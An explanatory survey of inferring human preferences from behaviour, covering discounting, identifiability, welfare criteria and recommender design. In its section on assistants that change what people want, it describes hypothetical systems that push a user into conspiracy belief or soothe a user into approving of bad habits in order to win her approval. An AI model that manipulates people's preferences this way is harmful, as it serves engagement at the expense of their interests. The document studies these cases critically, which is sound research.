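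Participants in the second experiment saw no earlier walks and were not told whether the person knew what was open. They wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. The same three kinds of explanation ranked highest for the program and the participants. Both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences, such as liking one donut store better than the other, above time inconsistency. The program ranked time inconsistency lower because time-inconsistent agents, whether naive or sophisticated, take these walks only if their utilities fall in a narrow range.

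In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the three walks with two visits to the donut store, and 54% judged that the person prefers the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the program's 0.59 and report a 95% interval of 7 percentage points either side of the 54%. With 50 participants, however, 7 points is about one standard error, and a 95% interval would be about 14 points either way, so the result is compatible with an even split. It still counts against the rule that people want whatever they choose most often, since about half the participants did not follow it.

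All three experiments use human judgement as the benchmark, because Alice and Beth have no true preferences to check the answers against. Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at reading each other's preferences in familiar situations, and list a better standard as a priority for later work. If people overestimate how much temptation affects what others choose for lunch, a program that agrees with them will make the same mistake.

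### What daily choices leave open

An observer could replace the hyperbolic discount in this method with two rewards and two discount factors, but the student's daily choices may contain too little information to estimate them. As before, she gets 0.5 from a day of play, with a discount factor of 0.5, and 0.3 from a day of work, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose a classmate has the same rewards but discounts both at 0.9. Both of them play every day, so their choices look the same, even though the classmate intends to keep playing and the student always intends to start work the next morning.

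If the student is naive, an observer cannot tell the two apart, however long they watch. Today's choice does not affect what either can do tomorrow, so the plans for later days cancel out when they compare play with work. Both prefer play by 0.2, and if they make random slips, they make them equally often. An observer who knows α can learn this difference of 0.2, but not the discount factors, which determine whether either of them has a conflict.

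Researchers call this partial identifiability, which means that several reward functions fit all possible behavioural data equally well. Under exponential discounting, they know exactly which reward functions behaviour cannot distinguish. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there. A Boltzmann-rational person's choices in a state depend only on the differences between the Q-values of the actions available there, so subtracting the same number Φ(s) from all of them does not change her choices. Two reward functions whose Q-values differ in this way differ by potential shaping, and Φ is the potential.

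*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the resulting theorem, which it credits to both economists and computer scientists. If the observer knows the environment and the discount factor, expert behaviour identifies the reward function up to a potential for each state, and no further. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a formula that produces every reward function compatible with a given pattern of choices:

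reward(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γ × the expected ν of the next state

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. The observer can choose any value ν(s) for each state before the end, and the formula gives a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly.

### Identifiability without exponential discounting

Skalse and Abate extend this theory to people who discount in other ways, in tasks that are certain to end. They define naive and sophisticated versions of Boltzmann rationality, each with its own Q-values, and prove that behaviour again determines the reward function up to potential shaping. Every choice of potential still gives an equivalent reward function, but there is no simple formula for it like the one above, because the value of a state no longer follows from the value of the next state alone. An observer can instead compute it by working backwards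 from the end of the task.

This ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants to predict what the person will do in the same environment. It matters if a machine uses the inferred rewards to plan with a different discount function, for example to find what the student would do without her bias. The student in the first numerical example gets 8 from a day of play and discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.3, so a reward one day away has a weight of 1/1.3, or about 0.77. The table shows three possible reward functions for a day of work.

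| Reward from work that day | Reward the day after | Value to her on the day | Value at γ = 0.9 | Best choice at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.69 | 9.00 | Work |
| 7.69 | 0 | 7.69 | 7.69 | Play |
| −10 | 23 | 7.69 | 10.70 | Work |

On the day of the choice, work is worth 7.69 to her in every row and play is worth 8. With α at 1, she plays on 58% of days whichever row is true. In the top row she is a procrastinator who, by the standard of exponential discounting, would be better off working. In the middle row, work is fairly pleasant but achieves nothing, so play is the better choice. In potential-shaping terms, moving from the top row to the middle one lowers the value of the day after work by 10 and raises the reward for working by just enough to keep the total value of working the same for a hyperbolic discounter. The total would fall for an exponential discounter with γ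 at 0.9, because she gives the second day more weight.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in any task that is certain to end and in which the person's actions affect which states she reaches. For every reward function in such a task, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the two discount functions give the same weight to a reward one step away, which for this student means a γ of 0.77. Even then, if the two functions differ at some longer delay that the task could involve, Skalse and Abate construct an environment in which the problem occurs. They conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone can be insufficient to describe what such a person wants, even with unlimited data.

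The theorem guarantees that a misleading partner exists, but that partner may be implausible. Anyone who knows that the student has an exam on Friday can rule out the middle row, in which work brings no later benefit. Economists and computer scientists usually remove the ambiguity with an outside assumption of this kind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions a recent one from van der Laan and colleagues, under which the observer can recover the reward function exactly if there is a known way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every state. For example, if the student could throw away the results of her work for a reward known to be 0, how often she kept them would show how much they were worth.

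Watching the person in several environments can also help. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch on reducing the ambiguity this way, though it covers only exponential discounting. The table suggests it could work here too. If the student had to make a binding choice a day earlier, play would be worth 6.15 to her. Work would be worth 6.25 in the top row but only 5.92 in the middle one, so she would choose work in the first case and play in the second.

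The theorems' other assumptions favour the observer, who knows the environment, the discount function, the person's type and how noisy her choices are. The theorems also require tasks with a known maximum length, so they do not cover the student's endless series of days. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when the observer has the wrong discount function, and they do not try to establish which of their behavioural models best describes real people.

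Schultheis and colleagues address the opposite problem, in which the observer knows the rewards and wants to infer the discount function. When a person switches from one action to another, the two actions must be equally valuable to her at that moment, so their method searches for the discount function that brings the two values as close together as possible at the switches. They tested it on two simulated tasks, one of them a choice between spending income and investing it, and it found parameters close to those that had generated the data. They had not yet applied it to people. In the student's case, the observer starts out knowing neither the rewards nor the discount factors.

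### Preferences and errors

A deeper difficulty is deciding which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

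A student who plays every day may be perfectly rational, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever she does. She may always choose the worst option by her own reward function, which gives −1 for whatever she does. Or she may act mechanically and value nothing. All three explanations predict her behaviour without error, and so does the ordinary one, that she values work and procrastinates.

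When theories fit the data equally well, scientists normally prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. They show that preferring the simplest pair doesn't single out the ordinary account. A program that describes any pair that fits can generate the person's behaviour by running the planner on the reward function, and a few extra lines can turn that behaviour into one of the three odd pairs. The odd pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner aim for the opposite also adds only a few symbols, so an account in which the student wants the reverse of everything she seems to want is about as simple as the ordinary one.

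They also argue that the ordinary account is much longer than the odd ones, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include such facts and settle questions on which people disagree, such as which choice is rational in certain gambles. Armstrong and Mindermann call this claim a conjecture, because they cannot define a reasonable account precisely enough to prove anything about its length.

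They acknowledge a weakness in their argument, which is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the ordinary account is a single character and all its rivals are very long. Their results apply to languages in which the basic steps, such as reversing a sign, are short. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, but designing a language to make the preferred answer short would only move the assumption from the theory into the language.

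Another response is to treat apparent biases as good use of limited mental resources, or as behaviour that was rational in the environment where humans evolved. The observer could then assume rationality again and infer the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely difficult in practice and would make human goals roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

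Even if all the accounts predict the same behaviour, it matters which one is true when a machine acts on one of them. A machine that gives the student more of what she values will do opposite things depending on which sign it puts on her reward function. By contrast, the post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, by one of the paper's two authors, accepts that the choice between two physical theories with identical predictions has no practical importance, because people can use either one.

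The most obvious objection is that people often infer each other's preferences and agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. They expect that a few of these assumptions, combined with enough data, might be sufficient to infer a person's preferences. Evans and colleagues' program already contains several, since it includes only agents who pursue their utilities with random mistakes and hyperbolic discounting. This excludes the possibility that Alice eats donuts because she hates them.

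The argument applies to the student's steep discounting of play. Armstrong's two-reward model treats it as part of what she wants, while an economist who describes present bias as an error treats it as part of the planner. Both accounts can predict the same days of play, so even an observer who knew both discount factors would have to decide whether the lower one is a preference or an error.

### How a known bias can help

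Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, reach the more hopeful conclusion that an observer who already knows how a person errs can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. For example, if the student with quasi-hyperbolic discounting has a β of 0.75 and a δ of 0.9, she plans a day ahead to work if play is worth less than 9 to her, but on the day she works only if play is worth less than 6.75. When she plans to work and then plays, an observer who knows β, δ and the value of work learns that play is worth between 6.75 and 9. A consistent student with the same δ would carry out her plan to work, and the observer would learn only that play is worth less than 9.

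Chan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. They altered the standard equation for rational planning one part at a time to produce eight biases, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and a form of hyperbolic discounting. In 20 small random worlds, the observer had to work out which of 64 reward functions a simulated person had. With 30 observed steps, seven of the eight biases had at least one strength at which the observer did better than with a rational person. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. At many other strengths, the biases made inference harder.

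In a driving simulation, the driver has one of four reward functions, which put different weights on speed, and the observer watches how the car merges into traffic. The last column converts the observer's average score into the probability the observer gives to the true reward function, compared with 25% for guessing.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Observer's log loss | Equivalent probability |
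|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The driver who looks seven steps ahead merges between two other cars whatever her preferences, so the observer learns almost nothing about what she wants. The short-sighted drivers also merge if they care little about speed, but if they care a lot, they try to overtake and end up off the road. The observer can therefore tell how much they care about speed by whether they make this mistake.

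The advantage disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased people as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, though, knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was enough to do better than assuming random noise. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than assuming there was none.

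These results do not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, since the researchers gave the observer the planner, which it could not have inferred from behaviour. They do show that knowing the planner is useful, but learning it from data has proved difficult. Chan and colleagues mention a 2019 attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn people's biases instead of assuming them, which improved very little on the noise model. Shah and colleagues attributed this to the brittleness of their neural network.

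Newer work relaxes other assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods, including that of Evans and colleagues, assume that a person behaves the same way throughout. It tries to infer the reward function of someone who is still learning how to act. If the student plays in September and works in November, she may have learned what suits her, with no change in her rewards or discounting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) studies people whose foresight depends on their situation. A student might plan for the whole term when she is in the library but only for the next hour when she is beside a friend with a game.

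### Data that could separate the two rewards

Daily choices cannot distinguish the student from her classmate who discounts everything at 0.9, but other evidence can, most directly a choice for a later date. If both must commit today to work or play tomorrow, the student picks work, because she values work at 0.27 and play at 0.25. The classmate picks play, valuing it at 0.45 and work at 0.27.

An experimenter could also vary how much reward play gives. The student is indifferent when play gives 0.3 if the choice takes effect today, 0.54 if it takes effect tomorrow, 0.97 the day after, and 1.75 the day after that. This threshold grows by a factor of 1.8 a day, which is 0.9 divided by 0.5. The experimenter can infer the ratio of her two discount factors from these choices, but not either factor separately, since 0.81 and 0.45 would produce the same answers. To find each one, the experimenter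 has to offer the same kind of reward on different dates. The student would give up 0.3 of long-term reward today for anything over 0.33 tomorrow, and 0.5 of short-term reward today only for more than 1.0 tomorrow.

The calculation assumes that the experimenter knows which activity gives which kind of reward and when each reward arrives. It also assumes that the student believes her choice is binding and the later reward is certain, and that she expects to enjoy play as much on Thursday as on Monday.

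Stated plans are easier to collect. When asked what they want to do tomorrow, the student answers "work" and the classmate answers "play". The wording matters, because a sophisticated student who is asked what she will do will correctly predict that she will play. The observer also has to assume that she is sincere and not just giving the answer she thinks a good student should give. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change even with the order of the questions. An observer who relies on such answers therefore needs a rule for deciding which order reveals a person's real values.

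A person who pays to restrict her own choices gives more convincing evidence of a conflict than one who only says she has one. Suppose someone offers the student a lock that closes the games from tomorrow. If she is sophisticated and expects to play forever without it, the lock raises the value of her future from 1.00 to 3.20. The classmate would refuse the lock even if it were free. An observer can therefore infer a conflict if the student buys the lock, but can't rule one out if she declines, because she may be naive. Buying it also doesn't show which kind of conflict she has, since she may only want to avoid the effort of resisting. Commitments can also look like ordinary errors. Beth's detour, for example, might be a walk to a closed noodle shop.

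The observer could also ask the student afterwards whether she was glad she had played. Some designers of recommender systems use such ratings to estimate what people value on reflection. But Armstrong's formula adds up only present and future rewards, so it does not determine how the student rates a day that is over. If she judges it by the rewards of the day itself, play scores 0.5 and work scores 0.3. If she judges it as she saw it the evening before, work scores 0.27 and play scores 0.25. The observer has to assume one standpoint or the other, and also assume that her answer was not affected by her mood or by the fact that the fun is over while the benefits of work are still to come. Chan and colleagues make the same point about experiments that ask people to report their reward functions directly: researchers who are wrong about which biases affect the reports will remain wrong about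 what the people want.

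## Which of the two rewards an assistant should serve

An assistant that had learned both of the student's rewards and both discount factors could predict that she will play tomorrow, and that today she would prefer to spend tomorrow working. These predictions would not determine whether it should open the game for her or hide it. Her choices are evidence about the descriptive question of what motivates her. To decide what is good for her, which is a normative question, the designer needs a welfare criterion, a rule for which of her conflicting preferences count towards her good.

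No formal model of her choices contains such a rule. Suppose "play" means sitting with her grandmother and "work" means unpaid overtime. The calculations would stay the same, but many people would now favour the activity she keeps choosing. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note that the same is true of their own examples. A different story with the same mathematics can change people's judgement of what a machine should do, so it may sometimes be impossible to identify the right objective from the formal structure alone. Google DeepMind (2020), summarising a paper by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, also concludes that technical work alone cannot settle which values a machine should have. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and disputes that preferences adequately represent a person's values.

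### The long-run view and the present self

Many economists who study present bias judge welfare by what they call the long-run criterion. They assume that exponential discounting at the rate δ describes a person's well-being, and treat the extra discount β as an error. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give the best argument for this view, which is that someone who chooses in advance is removed from the experience, so the choice does not trigger the processes behind lapses of self-control. The long-run view also matches how the student compares a given day's play with later rewards on every earlier day, when β shrinks both equally and the comparison depends on δ alone. β affects the comparison only on the day itself, when it shrinks the later rewards but not the play. In her first set of numbers, with δ at 0.9, work is worth 9 on the day and play 8, so by this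 criterion she should work.

The opposite view gives authority to the present self, because people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and over-intellectualise it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel add that counting choices can support this view too, since a person may face choices about the present more often than about distant dates. They conclude that choices alone are not enough to decide between the two views.

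The long-run view is also ambiguous when the student has two rewards. If only long-term reward counts, she should work from today, for a value of 3.0, because playing for a day first would reduce the value to 2.7. But if short-term reward also counts, and her error is discounting it too steeply, the obvious correction is to discount play at 0.9 as well. This is Armstrong's repair with a common discount factor, and it would lead a designer who wanted to make the student more patient to recommend endless play.

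### What her daily selves agree on

An assistant can find fault with endless play without choosing between the two rewards. Every morning, the student values working forever at 3.0 and playing forever at 1.0. The evening before, she values them at 2.7 and 0.5. So every day she plays, she ranks the life she is leading below a life of work. This argument does not apply to her classmate, who discounts both rewards at 0.9 and would rather play forever.

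Her selves on different days disagree about whether she should play once before starting work. Today's self values playing today and then working at 3.20, and starting work at once at 3.00. Yesterday's self slightly prefers starting work at once, valuing the same two plans at 2.68 and 2.70. Tomorrow's self is indifferent if she cares only about the future, because she works from then on under either plan. Whether she should play first depends on whether yesterday's wishes about today still count.

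### Choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (*The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2009) try to judge welfare without deciding which preferences are the true ones. Under their rule, option x is better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, regardless of circumstances such as when she chooses or how the options are presented. They prove that these rankings are never circular, and that no other rule can make more comparisons without sometimes overruling a choice.

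Suppose the student with quasi-hyperbolic discounting has a β of 0.75 and a δ of 0.9, play is worth 8, and work brings a reward r a day later. A day in advance, she chooses work if r is more than 8.89. On the day itself, she chooses work only if r is more than 11.85. Between these values, as with her actual r of 10, her choices conflict and the rule ranks neither option above the other. It ranks work above play only when r is more than 11.85, in which case she would do the work anyway.

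This follows because, under the rule, if a person picks something in a situation that counts, nothing else available can be unambiguously better. The student with two rewards chooses play each day, although she could have worked, and so ends up playing forever. If those daily choices count, no available alternative can be unambiguously better under the rule, even though all her daily selves dislike playing forever.

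Bernheim and Rangel therefore consider leaving some choices out. One proposal excludes decisions made in stages and keeps those that settle a whole plan at a single date, on the grounds that a staged decision does not express one coherent point of view. They prove that, under this rule, the best plan for a quasi-hyperbolic consumer dividing her wealth between dates is the one she prefers at the first moment. Later selves have less influence partly because nobody can observe which past they would choose. A person on day ten might be glad or sorry that she played on day one, but no choice she can make would show it.

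This proof does not cover the student, because she has to choose whole days of work or play, but the rule is still easy to apply. Endless play loses to endless work, which in turn loses to a plan with one day of play first, because only today's self can choose between those two. Plans with one, two or three days of play before work all remain, since on some later morning she would choose the longer spell of play. A plan with four days of play is worth 2.91 today and loses to starting work at once.

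The table compares the criteria so far.

| Whose preferences count | Best plan for the student |
|---|---|
| Long-term reward only | Work from today |
| Both rewards, each discounted at 0.9 | Play forever |
| The evening before, for each day | Work from today |
| Today's self, for all days | Play today, then work |
| Each day's self, for that day | Play forever, unless she keeps a personal rule |
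| All choices, if they never conflict | No verdict against playing forever |
| Binding choices only, if they never conflict | Play for one to three days, then work |

Bernheim and Rangel also suggest ignoring choices that people make while misunderstanding their options. They mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This choice doesn't show that the visitors want to be run over. By the same test, the student makes a mistake if she plays because she has the wrong date for her exam, but not if she knows the date and plays anyway.

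### Endorsement on reflection

Another criterion is which desire the student wants to act on. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about first-order ones. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, while his willing addict has the same craving and is content to act on it.

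Two students with identical rewards and discount factors can still differ in which desires they want to have. One wishes games didn't tempt her, while the other thinks putting off work is part of being young. Frankfurt's distinction gives an assistant a reason to hide the game from the first student and leave it available to the second. This criterion is attractive because the standard comes from the student herself rather than from an economist's view of patience.

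The philosopher Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is still only a desire. If the student can question her wish to play, she can also question her wish to be rid of that wish, and it is unclear why the desires at any level should count as more truly hers. Watson instead distinguished what a person values from what she merely wants. But an assistant would then have to find out what she values, which is at least as hard as finding out what she wants.

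What a person endorses on reflection also depends on when she reflects. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) make reflective endorsement a constraint on machines. They judge the whole course of events by the preferences the person holds at the end, and require the machine to limit how much she then wishes it had gone differently. They note that the result depends on which moment counts as the end, and they leave open which parts of the past she may imagine changing.

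### The case against the planner

The date matters because people regret self-denial as well as indulgence. The marketing researchers Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan call excessive farsightedness "hyperopia". In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), they asked people about past choices between work and pleasure, some from the previous week and others from about five years earlier. The further back the choice was, the more people regretted having chosen work. Kivetz and Keinan's explanation is that guilt about indulgence fades over time, while the sense of having missed out grows. They found the same pattern with university holidays, where students just back from one tended to wish they had studied more, while alumni looking back 40 years wished they had enjoyed themselves more.

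Such regret is consistent with the student's own rewards. If she looks back over 100 days and weights them equally, a life of play gives her 50 units of reward and a life of work gives her 30. Her verdict might depend on when an assistant asks for it, since she might feel guilty the same evening but nostalgic decades later.

Some people even commit themselves to indulgence. In *Self-Control for the Righteous* (2002), Kivetz and Itamar Simonson report that a substantial group preferred a luxury prize to cash of equal or greater value, because they expected to spend the cash on necessities. Choosing the luxury limits their later choices, as a savings account that bars withdrawals does, but it protects their short-term pleasures from their own prudence.

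A student's long-term wishes may not be entirely her own. She may endorse endless work because her parents expect it, and feel guilty on days when she has done nothing wrong. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want in matters such as work, care and obedience. If pressure can distort considered preferences as well as impulses, an assistant cannot assume that the considered ones are more authentic.

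The economist Robert Sugden rejects the search for the authentic preference. With Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he argued in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016) that behavioural economists imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone human being, without psychological evidence that such an agent exists. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he proposed judging people's situation by the opportunities open to them, whether or not their preferences are consistent. A responsible person, in his account, treats her past and future choices as her own, even if she does not now want them. On this view, the student has changed her mind and has no error to correct, so hiding the game only takes an opportunity away from her.

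Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman make a more practical objection in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020). A conflict between two choices does not show which one is wrong, and anyone who wants to correct present bias needs to know how strong it is in each person and how much that person already compensates for it. In the 2021 data on choices about money, 43% of the estimates showed either no present bias or a bias towards the future, so a correction based on the average would push many people towards more patience than they want. A student who already follows a rule of working every day needs no further push, and an assistant that also penalised play could cause the regrets that Kivetz and Keinan describe.

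Defenders of the planner can answer several of these points. The evidence on hyperopia supports giving short-term reward some weight, but not making each day's choice separately. The earlier plan of playing one day in seven has a value of 2.93 by the student's original sum, so she could avoid a life without play while losing little value. Regret felt years later may also be misleading, because alumni who wish they had gone out more already have the degrees they earned by studying.

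The reply to Sugden is that the student herself might pay to lose an opportunity, as a sophisticated student would pay for a lock on the games. An assistant can sell her the lock without a theory of an inner rational agent. This argument justifies restrictions only for people who ask for them, and in the Philippine savings experiment 72% of clients declined the restrictions they were offered. An assistant that has to decide what to show first also can't be neutral by doing nothing, because each arrangement of the screen makes either work or play a little easier.

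### The brain's own reward function

A designer might try to avoid these disputes by looking at the signals a person's brain learns from instead of her judgements. The philosopher Patrick Butlin considers this option in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), where he defines a person's reward function as her innate disposition to treat some things as valuable for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact have positive values, and injury and illness have negative ones. People have to learn to value books, sports or a particular friend. The innate function is more fundamental in the sense that it combines with a person's circumstances to produce her other values.

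Butlin proposes testing any such target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. He compares that life with the goods philosophers commonly list, including pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement. A high-reward life would contain plenty of food and little physical suffering, and probably good relationships. Knowledge and achievement seem the most likely to be missing. But psychologists have found that people are motivated to learn, explore and play for their own sake, and some researchers suggest this is because progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward life would include developing one's abilities.

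He then gives three reasons for pessimism:

- **The boundary of the agent.** In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, reward comes from outside the agent. A human brain has to generate its own reward signals, so the "agent" may be only a part of the brain. Direct brain stimulation could then count as a high-reward life.
- **Pleasure.** If reward is pleasure, any very pleasant life scores highly, including one spent in the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary Experience Machine, which feeds people simulated experiences. Many philosophers think such a life would not be good. The problem does not follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward or one kind of it.
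- **More than one function, or none.** People seem to learn values through several systems, and these may have different reward functions. It is also possible that reinforcement learning is a poor model of human valuing, in which case people have no reward function at all.

If the student had separate systems for play and work, the last difficulty would mean that the designer still had to choose which one to serve. The first two difficulties apply even if she has only one system. A designer could instead try to measure well-being directly, but Bernheim argues that both this approach and inferring well-being from choices have serious conceptual difficulties.

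### An adviser with a legal duty to the client

Lawyers have long had to decide when an agent should follow a client's wishes and when it should look after her interests. A fiduciary, such as a doctor, trustee or investment adviser, owes a legal duty of loyalty and care to the person who relies on them. The law imposes this duty because clients cannot judge an expert's work or write a contract that covers every situation. Benthall and Shekman (2023) think users of complex software are often in the same position, and in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* they set out how a designer could build a machine that meets such duties.

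They distinguish two versions of loyalty. Under the obedience model, the fiduciary follows the client's instructions. Under the best-interests model, which they prefer, the fiduciary has more discretion but must use it for the client's benefit. An example from Carroll and colleagues shows why obedience is not enough when a client changes her mind. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both instructions come from Alice, so a duty to obey her does not determine which one the assistant should follow.

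Benthall and Shekman suggest that correcting a client's time inconsistency may be a proper role for a fiduciary adviser. The machine would learn the client's reward function while assuming one level of patience, then use the same function with greater patience to make recommendations. They compare this to an investment adviser who encourages a client to think about the long term. The client can still refuse the recommendations, which partly answers the objection to paternalism.

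The proposal works for the student's first set of numbers if the machine is given the fact that work brings a reward of 10 one day later, because a more patient evaluation then favours work. If the machine has to infer the reward from her behaviour, it faces the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate identified, since her days of play also fit a reward function under which a patient adviser would recommend play. For the student with two discount factors, the advice also depends on which factor the adviser raises.

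Law can narrow the adviser's discretion by setting a standard for what a reasonable person would want. American trustees, for example, follow a "prudent investor rule" based on modern portfolio theory. Benthall and Shekman imagine a similar "prudent user rule", informed by research on addiction and well-being, and apply it to an invented social media company. The company argues in court that it acted in good faith because engagement, its measure of how much people use the service, shows what they want. Under the rule, relying on engagement like this would be negligent. With such a standard, the machine would not need to work out each user's true preferences, but Benthall and Shekman acknowledge that the standard could override real differences between people. The law is mostly unsettled on whether these duties apply to software at all.

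### Assistants that change what people want

The criteria so far assume that the student's rewards don't change while the assistant serves them. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their model adds the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods, to the state of the world. The machine's actions can change this cognitive state, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. The designer then has to choose which reward function to use to evaluate each step.

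One natural choice is to let the person judge each moment as she experiences it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him a believer. Bob now rates being shown them at −100, but once he believes, he rates each further showing at +100. The total after three steps is 100, so a system that plans more than two steps ahead will always convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly have this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

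Judging everything by a person's initial preferences creates different problems. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him a believer and draw him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. The objective can also lead the system to change a person's preferences. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though his new preferences give that life a reward of −10 per step. This is a harsher version of the problem with running the student's life by the preferences she had on her first day.

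Final preferences are even easier to exploit. Suppose Alice's assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than reminding her to eat well. She eats badly, stops minding, and in the end sincerely approves of the assistant's behavior. By her final preferences, the assistant has served her well, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start. An assistant could likewise win the student's final approval by persuading her that her degree does not matter.

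Making the system plan only one step ahead removes some kinds of influence, such as those that take several steps to work, but encourages others. Clickbait raises a user's reward today and erodes her trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead chooses it, while one that plans further ahead does not. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful.

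Carroll and colleagues' most cautious objective resembles the argument from the student's daily selves. It allows only policies that score at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. If the assistant can only help the student start work, and her daily selves are the only judges, the objective allows the help, because they all prefer working forever to playing forever. But if the assistant could also turn her into someone like her classmate, that possible self would veto the help, because she values endless play at 5.0 and endless work at 3.0. The more ways an assistant could change a person, the more vetoes there are, and in several of the paper's examples the objective allows only inaction.

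Kanwal and Tran take that result as a reason to judge changes in preferences instead of trying to prevent them. They describe a person's preferences as layers, running from immediate wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. The machine tries to improve her well-being, which it can only estimate, subject to five constraints. It should not create lasting conflict between the layers, and she should endorse the outcome on reflection. It should limit how far it moves her preferences, both at each step and in total, from how they would have developed under some baseline. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

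These constraints would rule out some of the worst cases. If an assistant talked the student out of caring about her degree, she might endorse the result at the end, but the assistant would probably have exceeded the limit on influence. The constraint on conflict between layers is less decisive because she can end the conflict by giving up either play or her ambition.

The limit on influence also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline for problems such as addiction, where a person's preferences may already be developing badly. They suggest that a human tutor might be a better comparison in education. With no intervention as the baseline, years of uninterrupted play would count as normal for the student, whereas a tutor baseline would allow the assistant to change her habits considerably. The paper offers a mathematical sketch without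 experiments and leaves the size of every limit open. Kanwal and Tran say that someone still has to decide which changes in a person count as improvements.

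## Recommender systems that model impulse and considered preference separately

A video site decides what to show the student next mainly from what she has watched before. Sites commonly rank items by engagement, such as clicks or viewing time, on the assumption that people spend time on what they value. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that relying on this assumption can harm users even if a company only wants to make them happy. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

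The models in this section separate a user's impulses from her considered preferences and judge recommendations by the latter. Some of the objections to favouring the planner also apply to this standard, but it defines the designer's problem precisely enough to calculate a solution.

### How long a session lasts

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user sees a series of items, such as posts or videos. While she is still interested, each item is worth v to her on average. Each item also takes time that would be worth W to her elsewhere. After each item, she stays interested with probability q. Otherwise she loses interest, and later items in that session have no value to her.

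Each item also has a probability p of triggering the user's impulsive system, in which case she moves on to the next item before considering whether to leave. Otherwise, she uses her reflective system to decide whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

A session therefore has two phases. She watches a first item, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the phase in which she benefits lasts 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once she has had enough, she watches one more item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) unwanted items. Each item in the first phase gives her a net benefit of v − W, and each unwanted one costs her W:

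average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective system foresees the unwanted items, much as a sophisticated agent would, so the user opens the app only if the net benefit is positive. This explains how someone can avoid an app for weeks and then spend a whole evening on it.

### Three ways to double a session

Suppose a video is worth 3 to the student while she is interested, and the same time spent working is worth 1. With q at 0.8 and p at 0, she watches five videos on average, for a net benefit of 10. The table compares this result with the results of three changes the site could make.

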